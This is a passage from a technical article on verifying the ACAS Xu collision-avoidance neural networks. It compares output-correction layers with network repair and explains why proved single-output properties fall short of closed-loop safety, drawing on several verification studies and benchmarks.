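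The theorem also doesn't specify which advisory should replace a wrong one. Suppose that in the head-on box a network scores COC 0.2, weak left 0.5, weak right 0.6, strong left 0.4 and strong right 0.9. The layer has to demote COC, and the general guarantee allows any of the four turns to replace it. The procedure in the appendix chooses strong left because it has the second-lowest score. For φ3, φ7 and φ8, this procedure always chooses the advisory that the network scored best among those the rule permits.

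That is a reasonable choice, but it relies on the scores of a network that has just made a serious mistake. If the network wrongly ranks left above right, the corrected output satisfies φ3 but turns the aircraft the wrong way. For these three rules, an engineer could get the same advisory with much simpler code that skips forbidden advisories. Sorting is useful mainly for rules that overlap and for rules such as φ2, which concern the order below first place.

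### How much the experiments test

Leino and colleagues applied the layer to all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with the nine rules that compare outputs, and compared the results with ART:

| | Networks that satisfy the rules | Agreement with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe networks, ART | 36 | 94.4% |
| 36 unsafe networks, layer | 36 | 100% |
| 9 safe networks, ART | 9 | 94.3% |
| 9 safe networks, layer | 9 | 100% |

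The test points were the 5,000 per network that Lin and colleagues had labelled with the original networks, so the originals score 100% by definition. The layer's 100% in the table means that it changed no advice on these points, not that the advice was correct.

This result was almost inevitable. The original networks violate only φ2, φ7 and φ8 of the nine rules, and correcting φ2 never changes the best advisory. The layer can therefore change the advice of only two networks, N_1,9 for φ7 and N_2,9 for φ8, so the figure for the other 43 is 100% by design. φ8 applies to only about a thousandth of the input range, which should include about five of N_2,9's test points. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that none of the test points violates a rule in a way that would force a change of advisory.

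The result for N_1,9 is more informative because φ7 covers the whole input range. None of the 5,000 points tested violates the rule, so the network probably advises a strong turn in less than 0.1% of that range.

The comparison with ART shows that correction disturbs a network less than retraining does, but exaggerates how much retraining disturbs it. Lin and colleagues reported 96.1% agreement for ART's repaired networks, while the repair loop reaches about 99.6%, although on different test inputs and only for φ2.

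The layer adds about 0.26 milliseconds per input on a desktop graphics card. That makes the small ACAS Xu networks up to eight times slower, but the delay is negligible for a controller that runs once per second. The added time does not depend on the size of the network. On CIFAR-100 photographs, it was 0.77 milliseconds for a network with a million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds for one with 24 million.

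On CIFAR-100, the original network broke the superclass rule on about 98% of inputs, and the layer removed every violation without reducing accuracy. Accuracy could not have fallen here either, because the rule takes the predicted class as given and restricts only the classes ranked below it. The layer moves the other four classes in the superclass into second through fifth place regardless of what the photograph shows, so the output satisfies the rule but contains no new information about the photograph.

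The layer also satisfied all 500 robustness properties of the network that predicts vehicle collisions, whereas ART had satisfied 481. It checks whether an input lies in one of 500 boxes and, if so, returns the label that the network gives at the centre of that box. The guarantee is valid for those boxes, but the layer makes the network no more robust outside them.

In the worst case, the number of groups in step 2 is the product of the number of groups in each rule, and deciding whether general ordering constraints can be satisfied is NP-complete. Leino and colleagues measured the running time on randomly generated rules and found that only the number of classes had much effect, because the layer usually finds a usable group early. ACAS Xu doesn't test this part of the method, because at most one of its nine rules applies to any input to a given network.

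### Choosing between them

A correction layer changes the output only where the rule applies, so the advice can switch abruptly at the rule's limits. For example, φ3 applies only up to a distance of 1,800 feet. If a network scores COC best at both 1,799 and 1,801 feet, the layer changes the advice to a turn at 1,799 feet and leaves it as COC at 1,801. A repaired network's scores can't jump like this because they are continuous. If a turn outranks COC up to the edge of the box, its score must be at least close to COC's just outside.

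Correction is better than repair where rounding is a concern, because the layer sorts the scores that the computer actually produced, whereas the proof for a repaired network may assume exact arithmetic. Correction also preserves φ1 on ACAS Xu, even though the layer's grammar cannot express that rule, which puts an upper limit on COC's score. φ1 and φ2 cover the same inputs, and correcting a violation of φ2 always lowers COC's score.

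For φ2, correction is probably the better choice. It enforces the rule without changing any best advisory, while a typical repair changes the advice at about 0.4% of the grid inputs to remove violations that Katz and colleagues describe as acceptable. The case for repair is stronger for φ8, because the network gives the wrong advisory and the lookup table can supply the right one for retraining.

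## What a proved property says about the aircraft

Even if a verifier proved all ten properties of repaired ACAS Xu networks, the aircraft could still collide, because each property constrains one output of one network at one instant. Whether they collide depends on the whole series of advisories, how the aircraft move between them, and which of the 45 networks the controller uses each second.

The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. "Collision" below means a near mid-air collision.

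### Colliding with every property proved

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are flying straight at each other, each at 1,000 feet per second. A strong turn moves the ownship along a circle with a radius of about 19,100 feet, so it needs about 4.4 seconds to get 500 feet off its old course. The aircraft close by about 8,700 feet in that time, so the turn has to begin at about that distance, but φ3 requires a turn only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.

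None of the other properties fills this gap. At equal altitude the controller uses the five networks for τ = 0, and the ten properties place no condition on these networks between 1,800 and 12,000 feet. Farther out, φ6 requires COC in some situations, and φ1 and φ2 limit how badly COC may score. Five networks that advised COC everywhere beyond about 1,800 feet could satisfy all of these properties and still let the aircraft fly into the intruder.

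Even if φ3 were extended to 9,000 feet, the aircraft could still fly almost straight on without violating it. The controller picks each network by the previous advisory, so it uses different networks after a left turn and after a right turn. Suppose one advises weak left and the next weak right, and they keep alternating. Some turn then outranks COC every second, so φ3 always holds, but the turns cancel out.

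### When the system averages its scores

The calculations so far assume that the system knows where the intruder is. In practice its sensors are imperfect, and as Leino and colleagues describe, it chooses the advisory with the best probability-weighted total over the possible states. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and that weak right and strong left score 9 in both. The other three advisories score as follows:

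| | COC | weak left | strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| State B | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 5 |

COC is best in neither state, so the network satisfies "COC is not best" in both. The system still issues COC, because COC has the lowest average. The two states needn't be equally likely. If state A has probability p, weak left averages 9 − 8p and strong right averages 1 + 8p, so COC has the lowest average whenever p is between 1/8 and 7/8.

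This can happen because the property's safe set is not convex. A fixed-label property survives averaging, because its safe set is.

Some disjunctive properties also survive averaging, and the weighted-average rule from the section on proofs identifies them. If one set of weights on the turns' margins over COC gives a negative sum at every input in a region, the sum stays negative when averaged over states in that region, so at least one turn still outranks COC. If no single set of weights works for the whole region, some mixture of its states makes COC best or tied for best. In the example, the margins of weak left and strong right are (−1, 7) in state A and (7, −1) in state B, so state A requires a weight above 7/8 on weak left and state B requires one below 1/8. A verifier that splits the region and uses different weights on each piece can prove the property for each individual state, but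 its proof does not cover averages across the pieces.

COC may even be the right advice in this example. If the scores are accurate expected penalties, COC has an expected penalty of only 2, while weak left and strong right each have a 50% chance of a penalty of 9, and the other two turns incur that penalty in either state. An engineer who wants to exclude COC anyway has to apply the rule to the totals instead of the network's outputs.

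### Following the aircraft over time

A closed-loop analysis follows an encounter step by step. At each step the controller calculates the distance and angles from the aircraft's positions and runs the matching network. The aircraft then flies the resulting advisory until the next step. Most studies use a simple model of flight for this,

dx/dt = v cos ω, dy/dt = v sin ω, dω/dt = u

where v is a constant speed, ω the heading and u the turn rate of the advisory. To prove anything, a tool has to follow a whole set of positions at once. If the network advises left in part of the set and right in the rest, the tool splits the set and follows both parts. The published results below all give the controller exact positions, so they do not test the averaging problem.

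In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues set up ten encounters at equal altitude. Eight start with the aircraft 43,736 feet apart, the radius of a weak turn at 1,145 feet per second. One is a head-on approach that starts with the aircraft 120,000 feet apart, each flying at 600 feet per second. In the other nine the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules generally separate opposing traffic by altitude. The controller ran every two seconds instead of every second.

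The verifiers NNV and nnenum both showed that all ten encounters were safe. NNV allowed the ownship's position to vary by 100 feet in each direction, and nnenum by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other. When the intruder chased the ownship from behind, NNV could vary only one coordinate, because varying both made the number of sets grow until the computer ran out of memory. In that encounter the advice could be strong left or weak right, depending on the ownship's exact position.

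These proofs cover a whole manoeuvre, which no ordering property does. But they apply only to small patches of starting positions, and each encounter has fixed speeds and headings for both aircraft.

### Collisions in the full operating range

Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for every speed, direction and heading in the networks' range. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Each encounter starts beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is inactive. They checked for a collision once per second.

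Their method changes the controller slightly. It rounds the relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before running the network, which they call state quantisation. Only finitely many inputs remain, so the proof just requires running the network on them. The search then works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gives 1,267,200 of them.
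2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until one lies beyond 60,760 feet. In the latter case the rounded system can reach a collision from a valid start.
5. Run the original networks, without rounding, from that start. If they avoid the collision, refine the grid and search again.

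Working backwards from collisions avoids exploring the many encounters in which nothing happens. The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the original networks collided too. Bak and Tran then tried narrower speed ranges:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | the original networks collide |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | the original networks collide |
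| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | the rounded system is safe |
| 200 | 185 | the rounded system is safe |

The positive results are proved only for the controller with the rounding step. An engineer could include that step in the real system, where it would make the networks behave like a large lookup table.

In one collision, the ownship starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range but is too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying one, the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into that path. Doing nothing would have been safe. A rule against COC cannot catch this fault, because the harmful advice is a turn.

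A third collision happens after 159 seconds, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice jumps from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction θ passes from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, straight behind the ownship, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. An ordering property cannot require the advice to be the same at −π and π, because that would mean comparing two runs of the network.

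The verdicts on the ten properties match the closed-loop results poorly. The five networks for τ = 0 satisfy every property written for them except φ2, yet they still steer aircraft into collisions. φ2 applies only when the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and at those speeds the rounded system provably avoids collisions. φ3 and φ4 also apply only at high ownship speeds, 980 feet per second or more. But in the collisions that Bak and Tran found by random simulation at equal altitude, the ownship's average speed was 133 feet per second and the intruder's was 998.

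Collisions were rare in those simulations. A batch of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude contained 17 on average, and a batch with changing altitude contained 0.07. In 150 million encounters at equal altitude, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 882 feet per second. These rates are a poor guide to real traffic because the simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from their ranges, whereas a real aircraft at 133 feet per second rarely meets one at 998.

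### Benchmarks since then

Sheikhi and Bak turned the problem into eight test cases, T1 to T8. T1 varies only the intruder's starting position. Later cases vary more quantities at once, up to T8, which varies the position, both speeds and the intruder's heading. They ran a million random encounters for each case.

In T8, at equal altitude, 0.0008% of runs ended in a collision, or eight per million. This agrees fairly well with the 11 per million that follow from the earlier simulations. (The results table's caption gives the unit as collisions per million, but the column heading gives percentages. The heading must be right, because a million runs cannot produce 0.0008 of a collision.) If the intruder turns steadily instead of flying straight, the rate rises to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn. The networks could not have prevented all of these collisions, because a faster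 intruder that keeps turning towards the ownship can always catch it.

Sheikhi and Bak thought in 2023 that the available tools could not fully verify T8. No tool can prove T8 safe for the original networks, because the random runs already include collisions. A tool could still determine which starting states are safe, beginning with the easier cases. Sheikhi and Bak also propose variants with sensor noise, inexact turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and a detailed model of an F-16, but they publish no collision rates for them.

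ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition for closed-loop verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks, which do not include the horizontal ACAS Xu networks. The closest is VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder, already descending, and must be more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten seconds. A pilot may follow an advisory with any of several accelerations. Most tools cannot track every choice, so they fix one in the middle of the permitted range or the one that brings the aircraft closest.

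| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | holds | holds |
| 22.5 | holds | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

Three tools agree on the middle column and two of them on the last, and each verdict took less than half a second. The violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second are not evidence against the network, however. By the benchmark's equations, no network could pass when the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second, because even the strongest climb that any advisory allows leaves it only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds.

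Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts of the returning tools are essentially the same as in 2025. They note that the networks in the competition are fairly simple compared with some that tools can analyse in isolation. Closed-loop verification is less advanced than the checking of single outputs, where several tools resolved all 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2025.

### Deriving the condition from the flight

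Another approach starts with the aircraft's motion and works out the condition each output must meet for the whole flight to be safe. The result is again a property of single outputs, so an ordinary verifier can check it. The region, however, comes from physics instead of an engineer's judgement.

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, did this for VerticalCAS. Their version has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network scores nine advisories. τ here means the time until the aircraft lose *horizontal* separation. If an advisory asks for a climb rate v_lo and the ownship accelerates at a from its current rate v_O, then once it has reached the target rate its height gain after τ seconds is

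v_lo·τ − (v_lo − v_O)² / (2a)

For example, suppose a level aircraft receives the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and accelerates at a quarter of gravity. After ten seconds it has gained about 211 feet, so it will clear an intruder flying level at its original altitude but hit one flying level 200 feet higher. The safe region of an advisory contains all the intruder positions that the ownship avoids by following that advisory throughout.

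This condition is too strict, since the system can change its advice a second later. Julian and colleagues therefore call an advisory "safeable" if it is safe already, or if the strongest reversal or strengthening at the next step can still prevent the collision. If the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable position will always be avoided. For each advisory k this gives a rule:

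wherever k is not safeable but some other advisory is, k must not be best

The postcondition has the same form as φ3's. The region is curved, so its boundary was replaced with straight segments, placed to cover too much rather than too little, and the region was cut into slices for Reluplex. The resulting 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine threads, and 3,957 of them (about 9.4%) produced counterexamples. In two thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised COC.

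Some of the counterexamples are not serious. In some places the region that forbids climbing touches the region that forbids descending at a single point. The network would have to switch advice exactly at that point, and a trained approximation will always miss it slightly. Julian and colleagues accept that the requirement is too strict, and suggest checking only positions where at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave a small zone in which the network may switch. They also had to assume that the aircraft might never regain horizontal separation, because the network does not receive the aircraft's relative horizontal speed, so some of the forbidden advice would not lead to a collision in a real encounter.

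### Conditions taken from a proof

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer give a general version of this approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine a program with continuous motion. Their method begins with a control envelope, a controller that lists every permitted action in each state without choosing among them. It also requires a proof that any sequence of permitted actions is safe indefinitely. The proof provides an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while it obeys the envelope.

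A car that follows another is a simple example. The envelope lets it brake fully at any time, keep its speed if one condition on distance and speed holds, or choose any acceleration within its limits if a stricter condition holds. Written as a formula, this is an "or" of three alternatives, some of which are available only in certain states. The property for the network is then

if the state is in the invariant, the network's action is one that the envelope permits

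If a verifier proves this for every input, the unlimited safety guarantee carries over to the car with the network in control.

Ordinary verifiers cannot handle such a formula directly, because it can contain nonlinear constraints that combine inputs and outputs, and it can nest "and" and "or" to any depth. Expanding the formula for the aircraft example in the usual way could produce up to 39 trillion queries. Teuber and colleagues instead divide the inputs into regions where the same conditions apply and collect all the forbidden outputs for each region, which reduces the number to about 19,000. They replace the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations, then use exact arithmetic to check whether each counterexample is real. One of their proofs depended on this check, because the approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

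The method was applied to eight VerticalCAS networks with an intruder in level flight. The two networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. For each of these, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours and listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs with unsafe advice. In one case, the network changed the advisory from a climb to a strong descent, and the aircraft collided six seconds later.

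Teuber and colleagues leave COC out of the two proofs, as did the study that supplied their envelope, so "safe" means only that none of the network's *other* advisories leads to a collision. This is a large gap because COC accounted for most of the unsafe advice in the earlier VerticalCAS results, and the proofs could therefore miss the most common fault. A partial search with intruders that climb or descend also found counterexamples for both of the safe networks. Still, the guarantee has no time limit and applies to the networks as they are, without the rounding step that Bak and Tran needed.

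### Why the hand-written properties are still useful

The best verifiers now settle most ACAS Xu queries within seconds, so an engineer can check the whole set of hand-written properties after every change to a network. By contrast, deriving a condition from how the aircraft flies requires a model of the aircraft, a proof about that model, and hours of computation.

A hand-written property also makes no assumption about what happens next. The closed-loop results for ACAS Xu mostly depend on the intruder flying straight and the ownship obeying instantly. A proof of φ3 establishes less than those results, but it remains valid if the intruder turns or the ownship responds late.

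Experts can also judge a rule about one situation by reading it, which helps them catch errors. In the summary of the ten properties by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the table lists strong right as the required answer for φ9, while the text and the original definition have strong left. The intruder in φ9 is ahead on the right, so anyone who pictures the encounter can see that the table is wrong. A similar error would be much harder to notice in a VerticalCAS formula, which can contain up to 112 distinct comparisons.

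The same summary criticises φ1 for limiting a score, which depends on how the designers built the network, and says the rule should limit the choice of advisory instead. Even so, checking the hand-written properties has exposed real problems. Checking φ8 revealed a fault that the engineers accepted, and checking φ2 showed that either the rule or the networks needed re-examining.

Closed-loop results can also suggest better rules of this kind. In the collision where the ownship turned back into the intruder's path, the system chose the wrong direction. If the intruder is coming from behind and its path lies to the left, a new property could forbid both left turns and allow COC or either right turn. This has the same form as φ7, so existing verifiers could check it unmodified. Setting the limits on distance and speed would be the difficult part, because crossing the intruder's path may be safe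 while the intruder is still far away.
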